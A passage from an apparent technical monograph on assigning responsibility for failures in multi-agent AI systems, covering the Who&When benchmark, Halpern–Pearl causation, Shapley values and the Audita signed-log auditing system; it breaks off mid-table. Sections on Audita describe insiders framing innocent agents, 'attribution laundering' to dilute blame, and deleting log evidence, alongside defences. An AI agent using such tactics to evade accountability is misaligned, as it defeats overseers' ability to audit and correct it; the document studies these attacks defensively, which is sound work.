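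| Rewrite the email at step 43 (two models) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change the refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Repairing either step 34 or step 43 can rescue the run. Under the Who&When rule, step 34 would be decisive if three successes out of five count as a rescue and not looking up the order was an error. But repairing step 43 is more reliable, and a developer would probably want to do that first. If different agents had taken the two steps, the rule would have assigned the failure to one agent even though the other could have prevented it more easily.

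The label also depends on what its creators count as decisive. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined sets of logs in which agents often fail by leaving something out. The labels usually mark the step where the agent gave up, so always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time. GPT-4o scored lower because it tended to pick an earlier cause. Another model's accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85% once it was told that the decisive step was the one where the agent gave up, so most of its apparent errors came from using a different definition.

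A failed attempt can change the conditions for the next one. Suppose agent B orders 60 of the supplier's 100 pumps. The supplier's service reserves them, but the connection drops before B receives a reply. B repeats the order, and the service rejects it because only 40 pumps are left. The first attempt caused the shortage, but in the log the second looks like the mistake because B ordered more pumps than were available. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends numbering attempts and recording the state at the start of each, so that a reviewer can tell a repeated decision from one made in a changed environment.

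Merging two agents' changes can break a program even when each change is valid on its own. Suppose agents A and B start from the same version. Agent A renames a function and updates every use of it, while agent B adds a new file that uses the old name. Each version passes its tests, but the merged program doesn't run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a log sorted by finishing time makes whichever agent finished last look responsible. The Who&When rule has the opposite bias, because it selects the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. If neither change counts as an error, it selects neither agent.

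In the oversold ledger, the formula would select whichever agent sold first. With a third sale of 7 units, it would select no agent, as the but-for test would, and the case would need a graded measure of responsibility. Who&When also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step, so it can label only an agent that acted and would miss a supervisor that stayed silent when it should have spoken up.

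### Recording an attribution as a claim

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes recording each attribution as a structured claim that another reviewer can check and dispute. For the broken merge, assuming that the system merged the two versions without testing the result, the claim might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| First upstream action | The system merged both changes without testing the combined program |
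| State transition | The main version went from working to not working |
| Dependency that carried the error | B's new file uses a name that A's change removed |
| Evidence | Both versions passed their own tests; the merged program fails where B's file uses the old name |
| Alternatives considered | A's renaming or B's new file, since undoing either would also repair the program |
| Confidence | High that the changes conflict; lower on who should have checked |
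| Reviewer | The engineer who signed the claim |

A Who&When label also gives a reason for the failure, but it must name one agent and one step. The claim makes it possible to say that both agents did acceptable work and that the merging procedure needs to change. The claim can also be wrong, but a colleague who thinks A should have searched for new uses of the old name can see which entry to challenge.

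Whether A should have searched depends on what A's job was. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* counts a missed chance to stop an error as decisive only if checking was that component's job, because reviewers otherwise tend to invent duties in hindsight. Canale and Soulis's results suggest why judging a component in hindsight would be unfair. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, improved the success rate by 45.2 points when it could read a whole failed run afterwards. When it supervised the same runs live and could change one action before it happened, the improvement was only 30.6 points.

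The monograph would also let a model rank suspicious steps or provisionally label minor failures, but have a named person decide any case that assigns responsibility within an organisation or changes what gets repaired. It bases this partly on the 2025 accuracy figures, which are now out of date. This division of work still seems sensible, because at the late-2026 rates a model reading a log names the wrong agent more than a quarter of the time and the wrong step nearly half the time.

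A reviewer may also leave a case unresolved, as long as they record which missing observation would have settled it. For the merge, that might be whether anyone had told A that B was adding a file.

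## Degrees of responsibility: actual causation among agents in a shared environment

A reviewer can have every relevant observation and still be unable to name a responsible agent. Suppose a third agent, C, joins the two that oversold the warehouse, and all three read a balance of 10 units and sell 7 each. The firm has promised 21 units, but no single sale is a but-for cause of the oversale, because any two sales would have exceeded the balance. This is called overdetermination.

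Since 2001, computer scientists have been developing definitions of cause that don't lead to the conclusion that nobody caused an outcome when three agents plainly did. They have also been developing ways to grade each agent's responsibility from 0 to 1. These grades are easy to calculate for the ledger, but they change readily when an investigator describes the same sales differently.

### The ledger as a set of equations

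Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a structural causal model, which consists of variables and the equations that fix their values. Exogenous variables come from outside the model, such as the customers' orders that prompt each agent to sell. The equations determine the others, which are called endogenous. The ledger needs four of these. A, B and C each equal 1 if the agent of that name sells its 7 units and 0 if it doesn't, and the fourth records the oversale:

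O = 1 if 7(A + B + C) > 10, and otherwise O = 0.

An investigator overrides one equation and solves the rest again to find what would have happened otherwise. Setting A to 0 leaves 14 units sold, so O is still 1. Setting both A and B to 0 leaves 7 units sold, so O becomes 0.

Only endogenous variables can be causes, so the choice of variables limits which causes a model can identify. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates this with a forest fire. A model with no variable for oxygen cannot count oxygen as a cause, which is sensible in most forests but perhaps not on Mount Everest. The ledger model assumes a database that accepts sales beyond the stock. If the model included a variable for whether the database accepts such sales, its permissiveness would be a but-for cause, because a stricter database would have prevented the oversale whatever the agents did.

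### What counts as an actual cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published their definition of actual cause in 2001. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some contingency, meaning a hypothetical setting of other variables, the outcome happens with the event and not without it.
3. The event includes nothing superfluous. If dropping a match caused a fire, "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause.

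A's sale counts as a cause under the contingency that B doesn't sell. In that case C sells 7 units, and the total is 14 if A sells and 7 if A doesn't.

A standard example shows why the second condition needs a safeguard. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If Suzy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw, which would seem to make his throw a cause as well. The full definition rules this out by also requiring the outcome to occur when variables on the path from event to outcome are set back to their actual values. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and with that fact held fixed, his throw doesn't break it, so his throw isn't a cause. Similarly, an agent that tries to delete a file just after another agent has deleted it is not a cause of the deletion.

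Halpern and Pearl tightened the safeguard in 2005 after a counterexample. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then restricted the contingencies. An investigator may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. B did sell, so the investigator can no longer suppose that B didn't, and A's sale is not a cause by itself. Any two of the sales together are a cause, so each sale is part of a cause.

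All three versions count every but-for cause as a cause, so they differ only on events that fail the but-for test. Halpern prefers the 2015 version because it is simpler and handles more of the standard puzzles, but he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

### Two ways to grade responsibility

Chockler and Halpern turn the original definition into a number. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. Otherwise,

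degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on this event. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning voter has degree 1. In the ledger, one other sale has to disappear before A's becomes decisive, so A's degree is 1/2, as are B's and C's. The permissive database, as a but-for cause, would have degree 1.

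The Shapley value, from game theory, instead divides the whole outcome among the agents. The three sales could enter the ledger in six possible orders, and in each one the second sale takes the total past 10. Each agent comes second in two of the six orders, so each receives 2/6 = 1/3. These orders are hypothetical, so it doesn't matter whose sale actually arrived first.

| Agents that each sell 7 of the 10 units | Degree of each | Shapley value of each |
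|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 20 | 1/19 | 1/20 |

When there are two agents, either could have prevented the oversale alone, and giving each a degree of responsibility of 1 expresses that well. Shapley values can be used to split a bill, but degrees of responsibility cannot, because they need not add up to 1.

Both numbers shrink as more agents are added, which seems perverse. Twenty agents would have promised 140 units in total, yet each would have a grade of about a twentieth. This is partly because O records only whether the firm oversold, not by how much. If the outcome is instead the size of the shortfall, the overdetermination disappears. The three sales leave the firm 11 units short, and removing any one sale would reduce the shortfall to 4, so each sale is a but-for cause of its size. Shapley values divide the 11 missing units equally, giving 3⅔ to each agent.

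Chockler and Halpern also define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

Suppose A had put the chance that nobody else was selling at 90%, that one other agent was selling at 8%, and that two were at 2%. Its degree of blame is then

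0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.09.

This seems fairer than calling A blameworthy merely because it could have declined to sell. The percentages are then open to dispute. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what a doctor should have known than about what the doctor knew. If the firm's agents had been colliding every day, the 90% figure would be hard to defend.

### When one owner has two of the agents

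Now suppose that two outside resellers own the agents. Hale owns A and B, and Orr owns C. An investigator who wants to assign responsibility to owners might replace the variables for A and B with a single variable for Hale that has two possible values, 14 units sold or none.

Without Hale's sales, Orr's 7 units would have been within the stock, so Hale is a but-for cause with degree 1. Orr's degree is 0 because Orr's sale makes no difference to whether the stock is oversold. If Hale sells 14 units, it is already oversold, and if Hale sells nothing, there is enough stock for Orr's 7.

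The sales are the same as before, but the model now has fewer alternatives. C's sale was decisive when exactly one of A and B sold, and an all-or-nothing variable cannot represent that case. If Hale can also sell 7, Orr's sale becomes a cause again under the 2001 definition, with degree of responsibility 1/2. It does not under the 2015 definition, because Hale actually sold 14 and that definition does not let the investigator change the amount.

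| Model | Hale | Orr |
|---|---|---|
| Hale sells 14 or 0; 2001 or 2015 definition | 1 | 0 |
| Hale sells 14, 7 or 0; 2001 definition | 1 | 1/2 |
| Hale sells 14, 7 or 0; 2015 definition | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, calculated by owner | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, calculated by agent and added up | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value of the 11-unit shortfall, calculated by owner | 7½ units | 3½ units |

Halpern discusses a close parallel in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, when 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. Under the older definitions, whether the smaller polluter is a cause depends on whether the larger one could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. In law, one would typically want to call the smaller polluter a contributing cause. Halpern is unsure of the right answer and asks whether it should depend on how much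 the larger polluter was able to dump.

Under the older definitions, adding an option that nobody chooses can change who counts as a cause. If a candidate wins 17–2, the two losing voters are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if there is a third candidate for whom nobody votes. The 2015 definition avoids this result, but the causes it identifies can also change when the same events are described with different variables.

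Which model fits Hale depends partly on the facts. If A and B act on one instruction, they would probably have sold together or not at all, so the all-or-nothing variable is reasonable. It isn't reasonable if they serve different customers independently. The resellers' interests also conflict, since Orr will want the all-or-nothing model and Hale will want Shapley values by agent. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* observes that causal disputes often come down to disputes about the model, which the formalism can describe precisely but cannot settle. The resellers would do better to agree on the variables before anything goes wrong, and to measure the size of the shortfall rather than record only whether there was one. Orr is then responsible for 3½ missing units if the calculation treats Hale as one party and 3⅔ if it treats A and B separately, so the grouping hardly matters.

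### Agents that react to one another

So far the three agents have acted at the same moment, without seeing one another's sales. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that act repeatedly and respond to what they see. A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is a standard model of several agents in an environment that each may see only in part. At every step:

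1. Each agent receives an observation of the environment's current state.
2. The agent updates its information state, which holds whatever it uses to decide.
3. Its policy gives a probability for each possible action, and the agent takes one.
4. The joint action, together with chance, produces the next state.

The probabilities can predict what usually follows an action but not what would have followed on one particular occasion. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore rewrite the process as a structural causal model. The next state becomes a fixed function of the current state, the agents' actions and a noise variable U that stands for luck:

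Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ).

Observations, information states and actions have similar equations. To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, the investigator changes that action, keeps all the random draws the same and recalculates everything that follows. Rerunning a language model from a saved step is different because each rerun makes new random draws.

More than one set of equations can fit the same probabilities. Suppose B sells half the time when it reads a balance of 10 and half the time when it reads 3. B might toss a coin and sell on heads whatever the balance, or it might sell on heads if the balance is 10 and on tails if it is 3. Both versions sell with the same probability at each balance, so no number of trials can distinguish them. But if B has just read 10 and sold, the coin must have come up heads, so the first version would also have sold at a balance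 of 3 and the second would not.

Triantafyllou and colleagues choose Gumbel-Max models, a family of equations that rules out the second version. In these models, a different result can replace the observed one only if the change made it relatively more likely. The assumption is sensible, but the agents' recorded behaviour cannot confirm it.

### Which reactions to hold fixed

Suppose the warehouse must keep 5 units in reserve. A sells 7 of the 10 units, which leaves 3. B is a backup agent that sells 7 units only if nobody else has sold any, so it does nothing. If A hadn't sold, B would have, and the reserve would still have been short.

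To prevent the reserve shortage, the investigator has to change A's sale and also stop B from reacting. When extended to sets of actions, the but-for test therefore treats "A sold and B held back" as a joint cause, which absurdly makes B's restraint partly to blame for the shortage. Triantafyllou and colleagues make the same point with an assassin who poisons a victim's water early but would otherwise have poisoned it later.

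The 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition handles the backup agent well, because it can hold B's inaction fixed and identify A's sale as the cause. It does worse when the second agent did react. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, an assassin who is watching poisons the wine, and the victim dies. With the poison held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

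Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a smallest set of actions whose change would have altered the outcome, with all other agents free to react. An action in the set is part of the cause if its agent would have been in the same information state in the altered history. Otherwise it is only part of the contingency. A's sale is the cause because A would have known the same things when it chose to sell, while B's restraint is a contingency because B would have seen no earlier sale. In the assassin example, changing the assassin's choice is enough to alter the outcome, so the set excludes the bodyguard's action.

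They also change how responsibility is graded. In their version of Chockler and Halpern's rule, an agent's degree of responsibility is the largest value of m/k over all the causes it takes part in, where m is the number of its own actions in the cause and k is the number of actions in the cause and the contingency together. An assassin who would have tried again later gets 1/2, while one who would have tried only once gets 1. It is hard to see why being willing to try again should halve an agent's responsibility. Their new rule instead leaves an agent's own contingent actions out of k, so both assassins get 1.

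The same adjustment can keep an owner from diluting its responsibility by adding a backup agent. If Hale ran both the selling agent and its backup, and the investigator counted their actions as Hale's, Hale's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 under the old rule and 1 under the new one.

### The card-game experiments

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a team version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. Two agents play against two opponents, and each player has cards numbered 1 to N. In each round the players bid for a prize card, and the team with the higher total takes it. The agents follow simple rules based on their own cards, the current prize and whether their team is ahead. The researchers used the definitions to identify which of the agents' plays caused them not to win.

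In one five-round game, all four players matched every prize and drew 0–0. An exhaustive search found 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and contingency that would have won the game for the agents. The first agent, Ag0, could have won by opening with a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5, with nothing else forced to change. Its partner, Ag1, had three winning alternatives to its opening 5, but each also required a change to one later play.

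Whether Ag0 or Ag1 bears more responsibility depends on how one counts the 19 combinations. Working through the list gives these grades:

| Grading rule | Ag0 | Ag1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler–Halpern: the largest share in any one cause | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average over distinct causes | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average over causes and alternative actions | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Average over all 19 combinations | 0.32 | 0.61 |
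| The same, weighted by how much the score would improve | 0.29 | 0.66 |

The first rule favours the agent with the easiest way to win, while the later ones favour the agent with more ways to win. Neither approach seems obviously wrong, but the choice would matter a great deal to an owner who had to pay according to one of these rules.

The main experiment covered 250 games that the agents failed to win, 50 for each N from 4 to 8. In at least half of the six-round games, where the agents take 12 actions, the Halpern–Pearl definition included in causes two or more actions that belonged in the contingency under the new test. The but-for definition did so for three or more actions.

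In the most affected games, correcting for each kind of disagreement changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50–112%, depending on the grading rule. The total can exceed 100% because each agent's degree can change by up to 100%. Under the Chockler–Halpern rule, removing causes that included unnecessary actions changed the degrees in only one of 250 games.

The experiment measures how often the other definitions disagree with the new one. It doesn't show that the new one is more accurate, because there is no independent list of true causes to check against. It does show that puzzles like the ones philosophers illustrate with poisoned drinks also come up often in an ordinary card game.

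### The cost of searching

Computing these degrees is hard in general, because an investigator may have to try every combination of alternative actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues kept the search manageable by using small games and considering at most four changed actions at a time. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a faster method based on Monte Carlo tree search, which tries moves partly at random, concentrating on those that have worked well.

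Their search first picks a time step, then an agent, then an alternative action, and can either stop or add another change. When a set of changes reverses the outcome, the program skips any larger set that contains it, because the extra changes are superfluous. A hint, such as how close the altered game came to a win, also guides the search.

In ten-round versions of two card games, the method found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps for Euchre and 350,000 for Spades. Exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion steps for a game of Euchre and 6.2 billion for one of Spades. In the largest version of team Goofspiel, with 13 rounds, the method reached the best known lower bounds in 96% of runs.

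These results assume that the program is given the luck in each game. Otherwise, it can infer ten plausible versions from the record and average the results. With this method, the largest error in either agent's degree was at most 0.25 in more than 75% of runs. That is a large error on a scale of 0 to 1, enough to turn a degree of 1/2 into 1/4. More computing time may not reduce it, because several versions of the luck may fit the record but give different results.

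Triantafyllou and Radanovic suggest traffic lights as an application but test only the card games. In their example, a driver waits too long at a junction, and the cause may be a decision by the agent that controls that junction or an earlier decision by an agent elsewhere.

### Responsibility for a probability

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* applies Shapley values to the probability of a harm, given the agents' strategies. For each group of agents, it assumes the group keeps its actual strategies while the other agents do whatever would make the harm least likely.

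Two driverless cars approach a snowy crossing, and neither brakes. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2. The second car has worse brakes and would have failed to stop with probability 0.6. If either car had stopped, there would have been no crash.

| Cars that keep their strategy of not braking | Lowest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.6 |
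| Second only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The first car's degree is the average of what it adds when it enters first and when it enters second:

½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64.

The second car's degree of responsibility is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The two cars' degrees add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because they might have crashed even if both had braked. The first car bears more responsibility because its better brakes could have done more to prevent the crash. Assigning more responsibility to cars with better brakes might discourage manufacturers from improving them.

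This method scores strategies rather than individual actions, so B, the backup agent, shares responsibility even though it sold nothing. A's sale and B's strategy would each guarantee a shortage even if the other agent did nothing, so each agent receives 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition gives B 0. That is surely the right score for deciding which agent caused this shortage, but 1/2 is more useful for deciding which agents need new instructions, because a warehouse that fixes only A will have the same shortage tomorrow.

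The calculation needs a modest amount of memory but can be slow, because it has to evaluate every group of agents, and 20 agents form more than a million groups.

### What a real deployment would need

Triantafyllou and colleagues' experiments assume that the investigator knows every agent's policy. A firm can approximate this for its own agents if it has kept the right model version, prompt and tools. It can rarely do so for anyone else's, which was also the difficulty in the Flash Crash.

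The investigator also needs each agent's information state. Even with a complete record, the test that separates causes from contingencies would be difficult to apply to a language model. An agent in the card game knows only its hand, the prize and whether its team is ahead, so it is easy to check whether that information would have been the same. A language model's context may contain thousands of words, and changing a timestamp makes it a different context. If the test were applied literally, almost every later action would count as a contingency, and most of the responsibility would fall on whoever acted first. The definition does not specify which differences matter, so somebody has to decide.

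The methods used in the card games also rely on a short, fixed list of possible actions. A selling agent might decline, sell 3 units, ask a colleague or propose delivery next week, and Orr's case showed that adding an option can change the verdict.

Above all, the investigator needs a trustworthy model of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Signed logs can establish what each agent did, but they can't record these alternative outcomes. Audita, the subject of the next section, combines signed logs with causal grading.

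Setting C to 0 in the three-agent ledger's equation assumes that the customer who wanted those 7 units would not have ordered from another agent. The customer might have gone to A instead. A had also read a balance of 10 and had not yet seen the other sales, so it might have accepted a second order if its rule checked each order separately. The firm would then still have promised 21 units. To know whether that would have happened, an investigator needs a model of the customers as well as the agents.

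## Audita: signed records combined with causal grading

Anyone who can edit a log can change the causal grades based on it, so *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that grades only evidence that has passed cryptographic checks. Du and Chen designed it at Duke University for factories and warehouses where language models direct robots. They have tested it on language-model pipelines and simulated robots, but not yet on physical ones.

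### From a message to a grade

Two planning agents, P1 and P2, each order a warehouse cart to speed up. A dispatcher turns the orders into one command, and the cart passes within half a metre of a worker. Either order alone would have had the same result. In Audita, each order is a signed message with five parts:

| Part | Entry for P1's order |
|---|---|
| Author | P1 |
| Content | Cart 3 should speed up to 2 metres per second |
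| Citations | The delivery request that P1 is acting on |
| Committed effect | Cart 3 travels at 2 metres per second |
| Signature | P1's key |

Ordinary agent logs lack the citations and the committed effect. P1 cites the delivery request as a reason for its action, so investigators don't have to infer the link. They can check the committed effect against the recorded state of the warehouse.

A recorder stores the messages, along with receipts from the agents that received them. At the end of each fixed period, the recorder signs a Merkle root, a single hash that depends on every message in the period, and chains it to the previous period's record. If the cart's maker, the warehouse operator and the insurer all keep the root, none of them can rewrite the history unnoticed. Deleting a message can also be detected, because the signed record still refers to it.

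After an incident, the operator defines the bad outcome as a condition that became true at a particular time, such as "the cart came within half a metre of a person". Audita does not cover harm that builds up slowly with no such moment. The software follows the citations back from the outcome and sorts the messages into certified, suspect and missing. Only certified messages can support a finding against an agent.

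The production gate then drops any message whose committed effect didn't happen or didn't carry through to the outcome. If a safety lock had kept P2's order from reaching the cart, the gate would drop the order before anyone asked a counterfactual question.

Audita then assigns each remaining agent a degree of responsibility, using Halpern's 2015 definition of cause. Removing one planner's order doesn't prevent the near miss, but removing both does, so P1 and P2 each get 1/2. The dispatcher and the cart's controller each get 1, because the cart would not have sped up without either of them. A higher degree than the planners' seems wrong for two programs that only passed an order on, so Audita marks them as "conduits". An agent cannot change its own degree by splitting one order into several messages.

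Finally, Audita reruns the incident with the alleged cause removed. It reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a margin set in advance. It is therefore more likely to miss a cause than to report a false one.

The same steps work for omissions. If a supervising agent had a duty to stop the cart when a person entered the corridor, but the agent didn't stop it, the missing stop order becomes a variable in the model. Rerunning the model with the order inserted shows whether it would have kept the worker safe.

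### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Audita's verdict has four parts, taken from the law of negligence: which duties the agent had, whether it broke any, whether it was a cause of the outcome, and how much harm resulted. An agent is culpable only if it broke a duty and was a cause of the outcome.

| | A cause of the near miss | Not a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a duty | P1 orders a speed above the limit: culpable | P2 gives the same order, but a lock blocks it: in breach only |
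| Kept its duties | The dispatcher passes the order on as required: involved only | An agent that runs a cart in another aisle: neither |

The formal definition does not require the breach and the cause to be the same message. An agent would apparently meet both conditions if it skipped an unrelated check and also gave a proper order that contributed to a collision. A court would normally ask whether the breach itself caused the harm.

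To decide whether an agent broke a duty, Audita uses only the agent's own messages, any required messages it failed to send, and what it had received, so another agent's accusation does not count as evidence.

In the three-agent stock ledger, each agent followed its own selling rule, so Audita would grade all three as involved and none as culpable. If the firm had registered a duty to reserve stock before selling, all three would be culpable for the same sales.

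Du and Chen tested how much the choice of duties affects culpability by changing only the registered standard and keeping the causal facts fixed. Culpability changed in 69.8% of incidents. They conclude that every verdict must be reported with the standard applied. Whoever writes the duties therefore does much to determine culpability before an incident occurs, and the operator, the cart's maker and the insurer would probably write different ones.

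### Framing an innocent agent

An insider with a valid key can make an innocent agent a but-for cause of a collision without forging anything. Suppose agent V sends a routine routing message. The insider has privately planned to send a dangerous speed command citing V's message if it arrives, and to behave normally otherwise. The message arrives and the command leads to a collision. Without V's message there would have been no collision, so V's degree of responsibility is 1. Every signature is valid, and the rerun correctly confirms that V's message was a but-for cause.

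A subtler attack doesn't touch V's part of the chain at all. V routes a cart through a corridor, and another agent makes it go too fast. The insider's registered plan was to send a second cart through, which would have caused a collision whatever V did. The insider holds that cart back:

| V's cart | Insider's cart | Collision? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Held back | Yes (what happened) |
| Not sent | Held back | No |
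| Sent | Sent | Yes |
| Not sent | Sent | Yes |

V is now decisive because the insider removed the other way the collision could have happened. The insider isn't a cause of the collision, because the collision would also have happened if the insider had sent the cart.

Du and Chen prove that neither attack can make V culpable, because V broke no duty of its own. They acknowledge that this follows from how they built the verdict. The attacks show why the breach requirement is necessary, since a system that reported only causes would have blamed V.

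Du and Chen also prove that Audita can expose the framing. It searches for the smallest set of departures from the insiders' registered behaviour whose reversal would stop V from being decisive. That set is a certificate that others can check by rerunning the incident. Datta, Garg and colleagues, in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, had earlier treated departures from a prescribed program as causes of a security failure. Du and Chen instead treat them as causes of V becoming decisive. Different registered behaviour could therefore produce a different certificate.

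In 600 simulated incidents, the attacks always raised V's degree of responsibility to 1 but never made V culpable, and the certificate always identified the insider. Du and Chen then tried to frame a supervisor that had stopped V's cart for a good reason. In all 330 trials, the certificate identified the real attacker, and it never marked the supervisor as culpable. Du and Chen derived these attacks from their own theorems, so the tests check that the software works as designed but don't cover other attacks that a real attacker might try.

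Guilty agents can attempt the reverse, which Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, call attribution laundering. They spread a harmful act over so many interchangeable agents that no single one is a but-for cause. To detect this, Sardianos and colleagues propose a "synergy residual":

(harm averted by removing all the agents − sum of the harm averted by removing each one alone) / harm averted by removing all the agents.

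For the ledger with three sales, this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, so only the combination was decisive. With two sales it is (1 − 2)/1 = −1, because either agent could have prevented the oversale. Backup systems installed for reliability would also score close to 1, so a high value doesn't prove that anyone intended to hide. Under Audita, adding agents lowers each agent's degree but never to 0, so any agent that had broken a duty would still be culpable.

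### Deleting the evidence

If someone deletes P2's order from the sealed record, P1 may look like the only cause of the near miss. Audita therefore reports P1's degree as a range, from 1/2 if P2's order existed as the record suggests to 1 if it didn't. Deleting messages can widen this range but cannot raise its lower end.

A culprit cannot clear itself by deleting messages either. Du and Chen prove that the upper end of its range never falls below the degree the full record established. The verdict also lists each missing message with its author. All this applies only after the recorder has sealed the period. Before then, a compromised recorder could drop a message without breaking a seal.

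The Audita experiments applied the same attacks to a signed record and an unsigned copy. Forged messages did not change the verdict from the signed record, but with the unsigned copy they caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 attempts. In 450 deletion tests on the signed record, the reported range always included the true degree.

### Why some failures escape the verdict

An agent can use a permitted method, faithfully report the answer it reaches, and still be wrong, and its mistake can ruin a batch of goods. A standard that uses only the record doesn't distinguish this honest error from good work, because the agent broke no rule.

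Du and Chen turn this into a theorem. A standard is sound if it never finds a compliant agent in breach, and complete if it catches every agent whose wrong output caused the harm. If compliant agents sometimes make mistakes, no standard based only on the record can be both, because soundness requires clearing an agent that made an honest error and completeness requires catching it. To avoid this conflict, the auditor would need to know the right answer, which means solving the agent's problem as well as auditing its work.

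The record can therefore certify that an agent kept its registered duties, but not that the agent was right. Künnemann, Garg and Backes proved a related limit for security protocols. Under realistic assumptions, it is impossible to identify every misbehaving party when several parties can misbehave separately or together.

### The arithmetic experiment

Du and Chen's first experiment used GSM8K, a public set of school-level maths problems. A planner divided each problem, three solvers worked in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers by a declared rule, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers deliberately introduced faults and generated three sets of 480 cases.

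Responsibility error measures the distance between the degrees of responsibility that a method reports and the true degrees, so a perfect score is 0. All the methods tested used Qwen2.5-72B.

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the correct answers | 0.170 |
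| Audita, not given the correct answers | 0.159 |

Audita performed no worse without the correct answers. Du and Chen explain that having the answers leads Audita to find honest solvers in breach, whereas the ground truth clears any agent that kept its duties. But the difference of 0.011 is well within the variation between the three sets, so it doesn't show that the answers made Audita perform worse.

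Without its duty rules, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time and much worse than Shapley values. The ground truth includes the same duty rules, so Audita has an advantage over methods that don't use them. The judge must also blame a single agent, so it is always partly wrong when two agents share responsibility. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, Shapley values beat Audita by 0.041 to 0.111.

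Du and Chen's comparison uses the single-step method to represent tools such as *Causal Agent Replay*, but leaves out that tool's Shapley mode, which gave scores of 0.44 and 0.45 to two equally necessary mistakes in an artificial test. The comparison is therefore fair to the single-step method but not to the tool as a whole.

They report that a solver and the aggregator jointly caused 95–98% of the failures, but their own counts for the three sets (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give 91–98%. None of the failures had the single-culprit structure that Who&When assumes. The researchers had expected joint causes to be rare, but the pipeline's design makes them likely, because every answer passes through an aggregator that would have prevented nearly all of these failures if it had carried out its duty. A team without such a role might produce far fewer joint causes.

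### Blame in Who&When

Du and Chen looked for the same pattern in Who&When. In 58.7% of its logs, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the labelled culprit. They identified these agents by role names such as "verifier" and "orchestrator". A role name doesn't prove that the agent had a duty to catch that particular error, or could have caught it, so 58.7% is better read as the share of logs where a second agent may have been responsible.

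Chen also helped create the benchmark, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* A different criticism of its single labels comes from In and colleagues, who found that when a model diagnoses the same log several times, its different answers often match the reasoning of different experts. They therefore blame much of the models' poor performance on the benchmark.

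Audita has no advantage on Who&When, because the Who&When logs are unsigned and can't be rerun. A reduced version that only reads the text named the right agent in 40.8% of logs, compared with 41–51% for judges using the same model. In Deng and colleagues' tests, a newer model that simply read the whole log did better than both.

The accuracy of reading alone can also depend heavily on where a fault occurs. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), models had to find a fault inserted into a chain of agents, and their accuracy ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on the fault's position. Position also explained the models' apparent bias toward their own side. In one setup, GPT was right 13.4% of the time when the fault began in its own company and 44.3% when it began elsewhere, but the difference disappeared once the comparison allowed for position.

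### CulpaBench

Du and Chen built their second test, CulpaBench, to cover the kinds of accident that a single label handles badly. It has over 1,000 incidents in a simulated facility, where a computer can rerun the physical events exactly. They ran 300 incidents of each of these five types:

| Type of incident | Language-model judge | One step at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
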